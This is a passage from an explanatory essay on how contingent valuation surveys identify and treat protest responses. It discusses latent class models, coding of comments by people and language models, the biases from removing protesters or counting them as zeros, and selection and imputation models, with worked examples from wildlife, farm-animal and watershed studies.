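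Scales also have a weakness, because a score doesn't show where protest begins. If agreeing that current taxes should pay were enough to count as protest, nearly nine in ten Douro visitors would be protesters. Dziegielewska and Mendelsohn (2007), in *Does "No" mean "No"?*, dealt with this by combining beliefs and behaviour. They asked about several goods, using both yes/no and open-ended questions, and put the belief questions to the whole sample. To count as a protester, a person had to reject every price, answer zero to every open-ended question and hold protest beliefs. Even under this strict rule, 27% of their Polish sample on air pollution were protesters. The rule gives good grounds for calling someone a protester, but it deliberately leaves out people who object but are still willing to pay.

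### Sorting people by their patterns of answers

A latent class model replaces the fixed cut-off with an estimate. It assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups ("latent" means not directly observed), and that people in different groups tend to answer differently. In the Douro study the model has this form:

probability of a person's answers = sum over the groups of (chance of being in the group × chance that someone in the group gives this payment answer at this price × chance that they give these ratings)

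A computer searches for the group sizes and answer patterns that make the data most probable. The researchers can then calculate how likely each person is to belong to each group.

For example, the simpler of the two models in the paper puts 26% of people in a group with strong protest attitudes. In that group 78.8% strongly agree that they already pay enough tax for the landscape, compared with 8.2% of everyone else. Someone who strongly agrees is therefore in the protest group with probability

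(0.26 × 0.788) ÷ (0.26 × 0.788 + 0.74 × 0.082) = 0.77

If the person also strongly agrees that the payment will not ensure the landscape's preservation, as 59.3% of the protest group and 1.6% of the others do, the probability that they belong to the protest group rises to 99%. This simplified calculation assumes that answers within a group are independent of each other, and it leaves out the payment answer and the person's age and employment, which the full model also uses.

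Cunha-e-Sá and colleagues suspected that some people's ratings of the statements were excuses. The statements came right after the payment question, so someone who had just refused to pay might exaggerate their distrust to avoid looking stingy or poor. The researchers call this justification bias. In their second model, which allows for it, 74% of the refusers in the non-protest group agreed that it was unfair to ask them, compared with 38% of the payers in that group.

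Allowing for this bias shrank the protest group only slightly, from 26% to 24%, but it changed who was in it. More refusers moved to the non-protest group and more payers to the protest group. The difference between the two groups' median willingness to pay fell from €11.40 to €5.40.

The evidence that people were making excuses is weaker than the name suggests. People who sincerely find a payment unfair will also refuse it more often, which could produce the same pattern. Everyone heard the questions in the same order, so researchers can't tell from the data whether refusing led people to complain or the other way round. In the published version, *Protesting and justifying* (2012), Cunha-e-Sá and colleagues attribute some of the influence to rational behaviour connected with people's budgets and some to justification. Mørkbak and colleagues similarly suspect that people who can't afford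 to pay may give another reason because they feel others expect them to contribute. If so, researchers are counting some people as protesters who are simply short of money.

Researchers also have to make important decisions when they use latent class models. In the Douro study, some tests favoured three groups and another favoured two. Cunha-e-Sá and colleagues chose two, because a model with three had more parameters than their sample could support. They named the groups "protesters" and "non-protesters" after seeing how they answered. The name "non-protesters" may be too strong, as they acknowledge that people in that group could be protesting too. In *Accounting for response biases in latent-class models for choices and attitudes*, Cunha-e-Sá, Nunes and Otrachshenko (2015) call their two groups "low-protester" and "high-protester" instead.

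The more cautious names fit the other evidence better. In *Protester or non-protester*, Meyerhoff, Bartczak and Liebe (2012) looked for a group with no protest beliefs in two contingent valuation surveys. They found no such group in either survey, but they found a group with strong protest beliefs in both. Protest seems to be a matter of degree, so any percentage of "protesters" depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Meyerhoff and colleagues also doubt that latent class models are the best way to estimate willingness to pay without bias, though they consider the models useful for describing who protests and how strongly.

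Frey and Pirscher sorted their respondents into five groups, and the two most inclined to protest were very different. One was mostly male, ate meat often and cared relatively little about the environment, while the other was mostly female, included many students and cared about animal rights. Calling both groups "protesters" would combine people who want little done for animals with people who want a great deal done. But the exact probabilities in the paper can't be right, because the group described as least likely to protest has a 19% chance of a zero protest, although only 8.7% of the whole sample were zero protesters. Frey and Pirscher also included their two definitions of protest in the model, so the groups partly reflect the coding rules that the method was supposed to improve on.

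### Writing the list and reading the comments

The list of reasons affects the answers, because people can only tick the reasons it includes. Frey and Pirscher offered no option for people who could not afford to pay more. They report that this reason hardly ever appeared in the free-text comments, whereas 27% gave it in a survey on biodiversity and water supply. But ticking a listed reason takes less effort than writing one, and the zero protesters had lower incomes than the rest of the sample. Some of them might have ticked "I can't afford it" if it had been listed, and most coding rules would then have classed them as true zeros.

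A list can also suggest reasons that people didn't already have. Someone with a vague dislike of the question may never have thought that animal welfare is a moral matter that shouldn't be valued in money, but may find this an appealing way to explain their reluctance. Justification bias, if it is real, would make people even more likely to choose respectable reasons like this one.

Free text lets people raise objections that the researchers did not foresee. In Frey and Pirscher's study, many people who wrote comments objected to paying for single improvements, such as more space, but strongly favoured paying for a guarantee that the animals were treated well in every respect, and said they would pay around €10 for it. These people had offered ordinary sums on the payment questions, so the researchers could not have detected their objection from the sums alone.

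Someone then has to read the comments and assign them to categories. Researchers usually check the result by having two people code the same answers independently and calculating Cohen's kappa, which measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who agree on 95% of answers when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of 0.9. Frey and Pirscher coded their comments by hand and don't mention checking agreement between coders. Even a high kappa would show only that the coders applied a rule in the same way. Two coders on the biosphere survey could have agreed perfectly that "I can't afford it" is a protest, while two on the fluoride survey could have agreed perfectly that it isn't.

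Language models can now do some of this reading. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 5,072 short answers in which members of a German panel explained why they take part in surveys. Two researchers had already sorted the answers into 22 categories, with agreement (kappa) of 0.91. The study scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A model scores well in a category if it finds most of the answers that belong there and adds few that don't. Macro F1 averages the category scores equally, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

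The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0.71 when the researchers gave it one example per category. After they trained it on 4,048 hand-coded answers, it scored 0.87 on the remaining answers. Without that training, all the models did worst on leftover categories such as "no reason" and "other", where they scored between 0.02 and 0.3. GPT-4o gave no usable category to more than 60% of the answers that people had coded as "no reason".

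The test dates from the winter of 2024–25, and today's models are much more capable. It also concerned people's reasons for taking part, which are easier to anticipate than their reasons for objecting. But the untrained models put too few answers under "other", which is where a human coder would have had to file a clear objection, because none of the 22 categories was for rejecting the question. The models would probably have filed some objections under ordinary reasons instead. Training reduces this problem, but a trained model also learns its coders' rule, including any questionable decision about what counts as a protest.

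## What bias follows from removing protesters or counting them as zeros?

Most researchers remove people whose answers they have labelled as protests, which Rankin and Robinson call the consensus view and the simplest solution. Others keep these people and record a payment of zero. Removal usually gives the higher average. To know which average is closer to the truth, researchers would need to know what the good is worth to the people who declined to say.

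### What does a refusal measure?

The economist Myrick Freeman made a well-known case for removal in a chapter of *Valuing Environmental Goods* by Cummings, Brookshire and Schulze (1986). Freeman defined the true value of an improvement as the sum that a person with enough experience to know their own preferences could give up for it and be exactly as well off as before. A survey answer is accurate if it matches that sum. Someone who answers zero because they already have a right to clean air has not reported such a sum. Freeman concluded that a person who refuses on ethical grounds "must be dropped from the sample when mean bids are calculated", and that researchers should drop protest zeros too.

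Freeman thought that dropping protesters could bias the average in either direction. Some protesters might be expressing a very high value in a non-economic way, and without them the average would be too low. But Freeman also cited work by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell suggesting that many people who don't answer are poor and have little education. If the good is worth relatively little to them, the average without them would be too high. Freeman thought an average that was too low was more likely, but called this a conjecture that nobody could test without an independent measure of people's true values. Researchers should therefore report how many people they dropped.

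The case for keeping the zero rests on the view that "respondents are essentially valuing a proposed policy, not just a commodity", as McGuirk, Stephenson and Taylor argued in a passage quoted by Halstead and colleagues. Alan Randall had developed this idea in another chapter of the book by Cummings and colleagues. On his account, people in a valuation survey approve or disapprove of a public policy based on what the good is worth to them, how the agency will decide whether to provide it, and how it will decide what they pay. If they dislike the payment more than they like the good, their refusal is a sincere answer to the offer.

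Randall's chapter supports this use of zeros less firmly than it may seem to. Randall was explaining why people's answers change when researchers describe a scenario differently, not discussing protests. Randall also notes that the standard economic model of value includes only the worth of the good itself. Elsewhere, the chapter advises analysts to focus on the "solid core" of reliable answers, which is closer to an argument for removing protesters.

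The right choice depends partly on what the number is for. If a state plans to raise property taxes to control carp and wants to know whether residents would be better off, their dislike of the tax is a real drawback of the plan, and there is no reason to ignore it. If a court wants to know how much an oil spill has cost the public, people's dislike of the tax has nothing to do with the harm, because the oil company will pay the damages and the questionnaire uses a tax only to get people to reveal a value. Halstead and colleagues similarly think that the policy argument may fail when researchers mainly want to value the good.

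Even when researchers are evaluating a policy, the argument for counting protesters as zeros fits people who object to the tax but not someone who refuses to put a price on an eagle, because that person has not weighed the eagle against the payment. A zero can also understate opposition. Suppose a cleaner lake is worth $12 to someone who would give up $15 to avoid a new tax. The plan as a whole leaves them $3 worse off, but a survey that doesn't accept negative amounts will count them as indifferent.

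### How large are the two errors?

Suppose that a share p of the people in a survey protest. Let P be the average value of the good to protesters, and N its average value to everyone else, including people with true zeros. The true average is

(1 − p)N + pP

A researcher who removes the protesters reports N. Subtracting the true average from N gives the error:

N − [(1 − p)N + pP] = p(N − P)

A researcher who counts the protesters as zeros reports (1 − p)N, and the error is

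(1 − p)N − [(1 − p)N + pP] = −pP

The table applies this to a survey in which 18% of people protest, about the average rate in environmental surveys, and the others value the good at $10 on average. Removing protesters gives an estimate of $10.00 and counting them as zeros gives $8.20, however much the protesters actually value the good.

| Average value to protesters | True average | Error from removal | Error from counting zeros |
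|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8.20 | +$1.80 | $0 |
| $4 | $8.92 | +$1.08 | −$0.72 |
| $5 | $9.10 | +$0.90 | −$0.90 |
| $12 | $10.36 | −$0.36 | −$2.16 |

Removing protesters gets closer to the truth than counting them as zeros only if P is more than half of N ($5 in this example). The share of protesters affects the size of both errors but not which one is larger. Researchers can calculate p and N from their data once they have chosen a coding rule, but they cannot calculate P, so they cannot tell from those data which error is larger.

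The choice can determine whether a project goes ahead. Suppose the project would cost $9.50 per person. A researcher who removes protesters will find that it is worth doing, and one who counts them as zeros will find that it isn't. The project should go ahead if the good is worth $12 to protesters, but not if it is worth $4.

Halstead and colleagues suggest reporting a range when nobody knows what the good is worth to protesters. Counting protesters as zeros gives the lower end. For the upper end, researchers can assign them the average of the other respondents or a value estimated from a statistical model. Reporting a range is better than choosing one figure without mentioning the other. But if the upper end is the other respondents' average, the true value is within the range only if protesters value the good no more than the others do. In the last row of the table, protesters value it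 more, so the true value is above both figures.

Counting protesters as zeros can also be defended even where removing them would be more accurate. Randall calls a method satisfactory if it never approves a project whose costs exceed its benefits, even if it rejects some good projects. As far as protest is concerned, counting protesters as zeros meets this standard if the project doesn't make them worse off. Removing them can overstate the benefits. But the standard treats approving a bad project as a more serious mistake than rejecting a good one. Wrongly rejecting a project might be worse if it would save a wetland that nobody could recreate.

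The formulas also assume that protesters have a value P, which some people deny. Someone who thinks that a species has a right to exist may accept no sum of money for its loss. If so, there is no true average against which to measure either error. Removing protesters still gives a meaningful average for the people who are willing to trade, but not for the public. Counting protesters as zeros gives what those same willing people would pay, averaged over everyone. Neither number measures what the loss means to the people who refused.

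### Eagles, coyotes and turkeys

The New England wildlife survey shows how much the treatment of protesters can matter. Halstead and colleagues divided the households into five groups and asked each to value something different: bald eagles, wild turkeys, both birds, coyote preservation or coyote control. Each household considered a yearly contribution of between $5 and $150 for five years. People could then write in a smaller amount if they said no or a larger one if they said yes.

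Halstead and colleagues analysed answers from 305 people, 207 of whom offered nothing. The researchers counted 98 of these 207 as protesters. About 63% of the protesters wanted the money to come from taxes and licence fees instead of donations, and the rest refused to put a dollar value on the animals. Another 42% of those who offered nothing chose "other" and wrote their own explanation, and the researchers counted none of them as protesters. Only 10% of those who offered nothing said that the animals were worth nothing to them (a later passage gives 6%).

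Halstead and colleagues then tested whether protesters were a distinct kind of person. They used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted combination of traits that best separates two groups, on 17 traits such as age, income, education, hunting and past donations to wildlife management. The combination accounted for less than 10% of the variation between the groups. It correctly identified 187 of the 207 non-protesters but only 27 of the 98 protesters, making 91 mistakes, compared with 98 if everyone had been classified as a non-protester.

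A second method, logistic regression, did no better. Past donations were the only trait with a statistically significant link to protest, and people who had donated more were less likely to protest. The text's description of protesters is also unreliable. It says they had lower incomes, but in both models higher incomes went with slightly more protest.

Removing protesters may not be safe even if they resemble other respondents in traits such as age and income. The formulas depend on what the good is worth to protesters, and people who share those traits can value an eagle very differently. Halstead and colleagues suspect that protesters may differ from other respondents mainly in their willingness to pay.

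The table gives their estimates with protesters counted as zeros (or noes) and with protesters removed. The average offer comes from the sums people named. The other rows come from curves the researchers fitted to the yes and no answers.

| Estimate, per person per year | Protesters kept | Protesters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $9.80 | $14.46 |
| Mean, linear curve | $7.93 | $11.66 |
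| Mean, logarithmic curve | $20.43 | $15.77 |
| Median, logarithmic curve | $7.00 | $9.00 |

The average offer rises by nearly half because the same total is divided among 207 people instead of 305. A researcher who accepted both the policy argument and Freeman's argument could count the payment objectors as zeros and remove only the ethical objectors, and the same answers would then average about $11. If the researchers had also removed everyone who wrote their own explanation for offering nothing, the average would have been about $25.

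Other questions in the survey give a rough idea of what wildlife was worth to the protesters. Removing protesters is more accurate than counting them as zeros if wildlife was worth more than half as much to them as to the others. When asked how much of an imagined $1,000 gift they would give to wildlife management, protesters said $36 on average, which is 47% of the others' $76. In the previous year, protesters had donated $11.61 on average, which is 34% of the others' $34.00. Both percentages are below half, so counting zeros would be slightly closer. If protesters' values were 47% of the others', the true average offer would be about $12, and both treatments would be wrong by more than $2.

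These comparisons are too crude to settle the matter, and they rank the two kinds of protester in opposite orders. Ethical objectors had donated 81% as much as non-protesters, and payment objectors only 15%. With the imaginary gift, payment objectors offered more, 57% compared with 32%. Low donations from people who object to funding wildlife through donations are weak evidence of how much they care about wildlife. The paper is also unclear about whether the comparison group was all non-protesters or only those who offered money. If it was the latter, the protesters' values relative to all non-protesters would be higher than these percentages, and removal might be the better choice.

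### When removal lowers the estimate

Removing people recorded as zeros always raises a plain average. But in the New England survey, removing protesters lowered the mean estimated from the logarithmic curve by 23%.

Protesters say no at every price, even $5. Including them makes support start low and seem to depend little on price, so the fitted curve is fairly flat. If the curve is logarithmic, support then falls very slowly as the price rises, and the few people who would supposedly pay huge sums can add a lot to the mean. Removing protesters makes the curve steeper. A standard logarithmic curve with the full sample's published median and mean has about 38% of people paying $10 and 2.4% paying $100. The equivalent curve without protesters has 45% paying $10 but only 1.3% paying $100.

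Removing only "no" answers cannot reduce the share of "yes" answers at any price in the data, so the fall in the mean comes from the shape of the curve, not from people's answers. The lower-bound method described earlier uses only the observed share of support at each price, so removing noes cannot lower its estimate. Halstead and colleagues found that their curves fitted the data equally well, so they could not use the data to choose between a curve whose mean rose and one whose mean fell.

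Removal can also lower an estimate when people are selling. In 1978, Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein mailed real cash offers of $1 to $200 to 237 Wisconsin hunters who held free permits to shoot one goose. They asked another 353 hunters how they would respond to such an offer. In their chapter in the book by Cummings and colleagues, they report that the average value of a permit was $63 with real offers and $101 with hypothetical ones. The gap suggested that hypothetical questions give misleading answers.

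Carson and Mitchell reanalysed the data and argued that many of the hunters who refused high offers were protesting against the study or the idea of selling permits. They removed everyone who had refused $75 or more in cash, about 10% of that sample, and everyone who had refused a hypothetical $50 or more, over half of the other sample. They also removed another 15 hunters who had neither cashed nor returned their cheques. The values from the two samples then no longer differed significantly, so hypothetical questions seemed to work.

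Bishop and Heberlein replied that few hunters would give up $75 to $200 in cash just to express an opinion. They thought the refusers were simply the hunters who most wanted to keep their permits. Hunters more committed to goose hunting were more likely to refuse at a given price, while attitudes towards valuation research and towards paying to hunt made no difference. This is a good argument for keeping people who refused real cash. It is weaker for the imaginary offers, because refusing those cost nothing, although the link with commitment held there too. If Bishop and Heberlein are right, the rule for removing protesters removed the people who valued their permits most and made the survey method look more accurate than it was.

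Published results also differ in direction. Frey and Pirscher cite a study of a protected wetland in Greece in which including protests raised willingness to pay by 46%. Adding zeros to a plain average can't raise it, so the analysis must have treated protests in some other way. By contrast, *The Effect of Protest Votes on the Estimates of Willingness to Pay* (Scarpa, 2001), on the recreational use of forests, reports that removing protesters would overestimate willingness to pay. This result depends on how well a statistical model corrects for who protests. The later journal version, *The Effect of Protest Votes on the Estimates of WTP* (Strazzera, Genius and colleagues, 2003), treats the problem as selection bias, the error that arises when the people who remain differ systematically from those whom researchers removed. In the forest study, that would mean that the people who remained valued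 the forests more than the protesters did.

### Protesters and very generous people

Frey and Pirscher recalculated the payments in their survey on farm animals for several groups. The table gives the average extra payment in euros.

| People included | Sparing male chicks | More space for pigs | Pain relief for piglets | More space for chickens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.97 | 2.89 | 2.61 | 1.03 |
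| All but those who offered a zero and gave a protest reason | 1.01 | 3.09 | 2.82 | 1.07 |
| All but those who gave a protest reason | 1.02 | 3.01 | 2.78 | 1.04 |
| All but those with very high offers | 0.58 | 2.10 | 1.72 | 0.65 |

Under the narrow definition of protest, removing protesters raises the payment for pig space by 20 cents. The formula for removal gives the same result. This group made up 8.7% of the sample and offered €0.83 on average (some had offered zero only on another question), and the others offered €3.09:

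0.087 × (3.09 − 0.83) = 0.20

Under the wide definition, protesters made up 32.3% of the sample, but removing them raises the average offer by only 12 cents because they offered €2.67 on average, nearly as much as everyone else. Counting all of them as zeros would be a serious mistake because it would discard their real offers and reduce the average to about €2.04.

These calculations show how removal changes the estimate, but not whether it improves it. The €0.83 is what protesters wrote down, which may differ from what space for pigs is worth to them. Frey and Pirscher write that excluding protesters biases the estimates significantly, but their tests show only that protesters offered less than other people. Protesters could have offered less even if their real values were the same as everyone else's, in which case removing them would have corrected the average.

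The decision whether to exclude very generous people mattered more. Frey and Pirscher classed offers as outliers if they were far above those of the middle half of the sample. Leaving these offers out lowers the four averages by 27% to 40%, roughly four to ten times the effect of removing the narrow group of protesters. The people who made them cared a lot about animal welfare and were the most altruistic group in the study. They may have exaggerated, since they didn't have to pay, but some may have meant what they wrote.

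Twenty people typed extreme figures such as 9999999 for at least one question. If they explained that they meant a high willingness to pay and voiced no protest, Frey and Pirscher replaced the figure with the highest amount in the survey, €30 for the questions about chickens and €100 for those about pigs. In a sample of 1,335, each person recorded at €100 raises the average by about 7 cents, so three such people have as much effect as removing all 116 zero protesters. Someone who types 9999999 could well be rejecting the idea that an animal's suffering has a price, and the researchers would have counted them as a protester if they had expressed that view by typing 0 and ticking the moral reason.

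Surveys with yes/no questions are similarly sensitive to the people who would pay the most. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, describe earlier studies in which analysts dropped the highest prices and everyone who had been asked about them. Average willingness to pay fell to between 34% and 75% of its original level. In one of these studies, on migratory birds, close to 30% of people had agreed to pay $1,000. Researchers who remove protesters but keep such answers, or the reverse, are choosing whose extreme answers to believe.

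### People who were never eligible

Frey and Pirscher excluded 325 vegetarians and vegans at the start, almost a fifth of those who completed the survey. These respondents outnumbered the zero protesters by nearly three to one, and neither the protest rates nor the recalculated payments include them.

The exclusion makes sense for some purposes. A supermarket that wants to know how much more it could charge for pork doesn't need the views of people who would never buy it. A vegetarian would pay nothing extra for a pork chop, however much they care about pigs. But a government deciding whether to require more space for pigs would want to know what the change is worth to everyone, including people who gave up meat because they care about how farms treat animals.

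The effect could be large. If the extra space were worth nothing to the people the researchers excluded, the average for everyone who completed the survey would be about €2.32 instead of €2.89. If it were worth as much to them as to the very generous group, who offered €10.63 on average, the overall average would be about €4.40. This range is much wider than any treatment of the zero protesters could produce. The survey can't narrow it, because a question about a surcharge on meat doesn't measure what animal welfare is worth to someone who doesn't eat meat.

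Removing protesters through eligibility rules is easy to miss because the rules seem to define the population rather than deal with protest. The same could happen with AI. A developer that consults only its own users about how a chatbot should behave will leave out people who refuse to use chatbots on principle. Its records would then show few objections even though nobody had removed any.

### Who is left in the data?

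Removing protesters shifts their weight to everyone else. In New England, removing the 98 protesters leaves an average based on 207 people, each of whom counts for about one and a half people in the original sample. This would not bias the average if protesters valued wildlife as much as the others on average. Rankin and Robinson report that removal is defensible only if protesters do not differ significantly from people who offer money, and they think protesters are unlikely to be representative of the population.

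The differences vary from study to study. Frey and Pirscher's zero protesters were younger than the rest of the sample, had lower incomes and were more often women. Rankin and Robinson cite several studies in which older people protested more and several in which men did. Removing protesters therefore doesn't change the sample in a consistent way, and researchers can't correct for it with a rule of thumb. They can compare the people they removed with the people they kept, but the New England survey shows that comparing ages and incomes may miss the difference that matters.

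Rankin and Robinson also cite the panel that NOAA appointed after the Exxon Valdez spill, which feared that the people left in a survey might be "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts". The panel was concerned about the combined effect of several losses, although Rankin and Robinson present its warning as one about removing protesters. Even in very good surveys, at least a fifth of the people selected usually don't take part, and others skip the question about money. Researchers then remove protest zeros, implausibly high offers and other awkward answers. The panel warned that the final response rate could become so low that the remaining people no longer resembled the public.

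In the New England survey, the researchers wrote to 1,500 households, and the average without protesters comes from 207 people, about 14% of that number. Most of the others didn't reply or gave no usable answer, and removing protesters then cut the remaining group by about a third. The people who remain are likely to be unusually interested in wildlife and unusually comfortable with pricing it.

Removal has a similar effect when the result is a vote instead of a price. Suppose 30% of the people in a public consultation reject a question about what a chatbot should say, and 60% of the rest favour a particular rule. If the developer removes the objectors, it can report 60% support, although only 42% of the people it asked favour the rule. Someone who sees only the 60% will not know that the rule lacks a majority.

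## Can a statistical model recover what protesters would have said?

A model can estimate what protesters would have said, but only by assuming something about them that can't be learned from their responses. Researchers use the answers of people who did answer the question to infer what the good is worth to protesters. The methods differ mainly in how they link the two groups.

### Borrowing answers from similar people

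The simplest method gives every protester the average of the other respondents. This leaves the overall average exactly where removal would put it, so it has the same error. A regression uses more information:

predicted value = a + b × income + c × age + …

Researchers fit a statistical model to the responses of people who answered, then enter each protester's income, age and other traits to predict the value they would have given. A low-income protester will usually get a lower predicted value than a rich one. But treating these guesses as real answers makes the result look more certain than it is.

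Multiple imputation deals with this by filling in each missing answer several times. The computer adds random variation to the predictions and produces, say, 20 completed data sets. Researchers calculate the average in each one and then take the average of the 20 results. They work out the uncertainty from

total variance = average variance within the data sets + (1 + 1/M) × variance between them

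where M is the number of data sets. If the filled-in answers vary a lot from one data set to the next, the margin of error grows.

A variant called predictive mean matching copies a real answer from someone whose predicted value is close to the protester's. The copied answers then include the zeros and the few very large sums that people give, which a smooth curve would miss.

All these versions that use traits rely on one assumption:

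average value among protesters with certain traits = average value among non-protesters with the same traits

Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". The name is misleading, because the assumption allows protest to depend on any trait that the researchers recorded. It only requires that, among people with the same recorded traits, protest doesn't depend on how much they value the good. The margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that this is false. In the New England wildlife survey, 17 traits barely distinguished protesters from other people, so imputing protesters' answers from those traits would probably have given nearly the same average as removing the protesters.

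*Prevalence of Missing Values and Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation* (2021), a review of dental studies, recommends multiple imputation partly because it increases statistical power. This advantage is doubtful here because the filled-in figures contain nothing that protesters said about the treatment's value.

### A hidden cause of both protest and value

The economist James Heckman's selection model allows protesters to differ from other people in ways that nobody recorded. It has two equations:

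a person answers if Z + u > 0

value = X + v

Z and X are weighted sums of recorded traits, while u and v stand for everything else that affects the two outcomes. The model estimates the correlation between u and v, written ρ. If ρ is positive, people who are more willing to answer also tend to value the good more, so protesters value it less than similar people who answered. Among those who answered,

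average value = X + ρσλ

where σ measures how widely v varies. The term λ is large for people who answered even though their traits made a protest likely. If these people offer unusually large sums for people with their traits, the model infers that ρ is positive. It then gives protesters lower values.

This inference requires the joint distribution of u and v to be a two-dimensional bell curve. Offers of money rarely fit it, because many people offer nothing and a few offer huge sums. Taking logarithms helps with the huge sums but not with the zeros.

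In practice the model also needs a variable that affects whether people protest but not how much they value the good. Without one, λ depends on the same traits as X, and their effects are hard to separate. Strazzera, Genius and colleagues describe this problem in the best-fitting version of their forest study, where estimating the two equations together worked better than estimating them one after the other. Calia and Strazzera (2001), in *A sample selection model for protest votes in contingent valuation analyses*, warn that many values of ρ may fit the data almost equally well, so researchers can't tell whether there is any selection bias. They still recommend the model because it takes this uncertainty into account. That is reasonable if researchers publish the whole interval and not just its midpoint.

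Such a variable is hard to find because the common motives for protest also affect how much people value the programme. Someone who distrusts the government is more likely to protest against a tax, and also has reason to think the programme will fail and is therefore worth little. So a question about trust belongs in both equations. Leaving it out of both doesn't help, because distrust then becomes part of u and v.

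Features of the survey look more promising because researchers can assign them at random. For example, a pushy interviewer might reduce protest without changing how much anyone values a river. But if people name a sum because they feel pressured, the interviewer also affects the recorded amounts.

*Protest Adjustments in the Valuation of Watershed Restoration Using Payment Card Data* (Collins and Rosenberger, 2007) shows how much can depend on the model. The researchers asked households near the Cheat River in West Virginia for a one-time donation to clean up acid water from mines. Of those who replied, 170 would pay and 44 protested, mostly because they thought someone else should pay. Another 63 said they couldn't afford it or that acid water was not the problem, and the researchers counted them as true zeros.

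A model of the payers alone put their average value at $97.61. The selection model, which estimated ρ at 0.86, cut this to $24.39 and put the protesters' value at $10.09. The average for the whole sample, including true zeros, fell from about $60 to $16.57. Within the selection model, the treatment of protesters mattered much less. Giving them the sample's average value raised the whole-sample average to $19, and giving them zero lowered it to $15.

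An average of $24.39 is hard to believe. A third of the payers chose amounts between $5 and $40, half between $50 and $150, and the rest $200 or more. Even if everyone meant the bottom of their range, the average would be about $94. Collins and Rosenberger suggest that payers exaggerated because the donation was imaginary. They may have, but a selection model can't show whether people would actually pay what they said.

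The $10.09 estimate for the protesters is also based on less evidence than it seems. Collins and Rosenberger note that they could have entered any amount for the protesters without changing the results. The estimate comes from the payers' answers, the protesters' traits and the assumed distribution.

### Making room for true zeros

A double-hurdle model separates people who refuse to take part from people who take part and would pay nothing. A person states a positive amount only after clearing both hurdles:

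chance of a positive amount = chance of not protesting × chance that the value is above zero

Multiplying the two chances assumes that the hurdles are independent once the model accounts for recorded traits. The economist John Cragg made this assumption in the original version, which he proposed in 1971 for consumer purchases. For protesters, it means that they value the good as much as other people with the same traits, and the same assumption is used in imputation. Rankin and Robinson cite a health economics review that judged the double-hurdle model the most suitable for zeros and protests.

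Researchers still have to decide which hurdle each person failed. *Estimating willingness to pay for public health insurance* (2022), a study in Tunisia, did this by asking whether people would join the insurance scheme if it were free or very cheap. It classified those who would join on those terms but pay nothing as true zeros, and those who still refused as protesters. The test is neat, but a person could also refuse free insurance because they already have something better.

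Yu and Abler's *Incorporating Zero and Missing Responses into CVM with Open-Ended Bidding* extends the idea to four steps in a survey about cleaner air in Beijing. People decide whether to protest, then whether the improvement is worth anything to them, then whether they can name a sum, and finally what the sum is. The average was about 120 yuan per household.

To make the model solvable, Yu and Abler assume that the unrecorded causes of each decision correlate only with those of the decision just before it. Distrust could easily violate this assumption, since it might cause some people to protest at the first step and others to offer less at the last step.

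In *Modeling Willingness to Pay for Land Conservation Easements*, Cho, Yen and colleagues (2008) compare two ways of combining zeros and protests. An easement is an agreement that restricts building on a piece of land. Of 321 people in Macon County, North Carolina, 182 would pay towards easements, 41 were true zeros and 98 protested because they opposed using extra taxes or doubted that easements would work.

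The first model ranks the responses, with protest between a true zero and a payment. The second has one equation for whether people protest and another for value, which can be a true zero. The first gives $18.56 per household per year and the second $13.31. The county could protect about 187 acres a year with the first amount and 134 with the second.

A statistical test of fit favoured the first model. But the data don't include what easements were worth to protesters, so a good fit can't show that a model is right about them. Cho and colleagues also tried ranking protests below true zeros, which made little difference. When they treated protests as positive values, the calculation failed. They concluded that protesters probably didn't have positive values, but the failure is weak evidence for that.

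Neither headline figure includes an estimate of what protesters would have paid. Both multiply the average payment among payers by the chance that a household pays, so a protesting household counts as paying nothing. The raw answers average $14.04 if protesters count as zeros and $20.21 without them. The models correct for selection when they estimate how traits such as income affect payment, but a reader might wrongly assume that the headline figures include an estimate for protesters.

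A spike model treats true zeros as a lump, or spike, in the distribution of values. If s is the share of people whose value is zero, then

average value = (1 − s) × average among people with a positive value

The economist Bengt Kriström introduced the model in 1997. It assumes that everyone in the spike really has a value of zero, so researchers can't use it to decide what to do with protesters. In Macon County the payers offered $24.76 on average. If only the true zeros are in the spike, s is 18% and the average is $20.21. If protesters are in it too, s is 43% and the average is $14.04. Researchers get the same two averages by removing protesters and by counting them as zeros, respectively.

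*Modelling zero values and protest responses in contingent valuation surveys* (Strazzera, Scarpa and colleagues, 2003) therefore combines a model of true zeros with a selection equation for protests. This separates true zeros from protests, but the selection equation still has to meet Heckman's conditions.

*A general model for treatment of protests and no-answer responses* (Wu, Chen and Liou, 2017) also accounts for people who choose "no answer". In the paper's survey of 405 people about a coastal wetland in Taiwan, 24% protested and 17% gave no answer. One equation estimates the chance of each kind of response, and its results are used to correct the value equation. Wu and colleagues report that older methods produce totals 26% to 67% lower than theirs.

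Much of this gap comes from how Wu and colleagues calculated the totals. They multiplied the older methods' averages by only 59% of households, leaving out the shares that had protested or not answered. Removing protesters gave the highest average per household. If they had multiplied that average by all households, as researchers would if they took the remaining sample to represent the public, removal would have produced a larger total than the new model.

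None of these three applications has a convincing variable that affects protest but not value. In the studies by Cho and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, every trait in the protest equation also appears in the value equation. Collins and Rosenberger left some variables out of the value equation, but they chose them for their weak statistical links. One was whether people thought acid pollution was very widespread in the state's rivers, and that belief could well affect what they would give to clean up a river.

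### Hiding answers to see whether models can find them

Researchers can test a model by hiding answers they already have and checking how well the model estimates them. *Handling protest responses in Contingent Valuation surveys* (Pennington, Gomes and Donaldson, 2017) did this with a survey of 13,657 people in nine European countries about what they would pay for health gains worth about one extra year in full health. The test used 7,938 answers to a question about a gain in quality of life over four years.

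They hid answers in several ways and repeated each test 500 times. The table shows the average error in the estimated value for the people whose answers they hid.

| Whose answers the researchers hid | True average | Error with imputation | Error with Heckman's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chosen at random | $10,910 | −$423 | −$4,345 |
| People who protested at another question | $3,970 | +$637 | −$2,234 |
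| More often people with high values | $17,968 | −$4,959 | −$10,011 |
| People who protested at another question, with the models not using answers to other questions | $3,970 | +$5,798 | −$1,492 |

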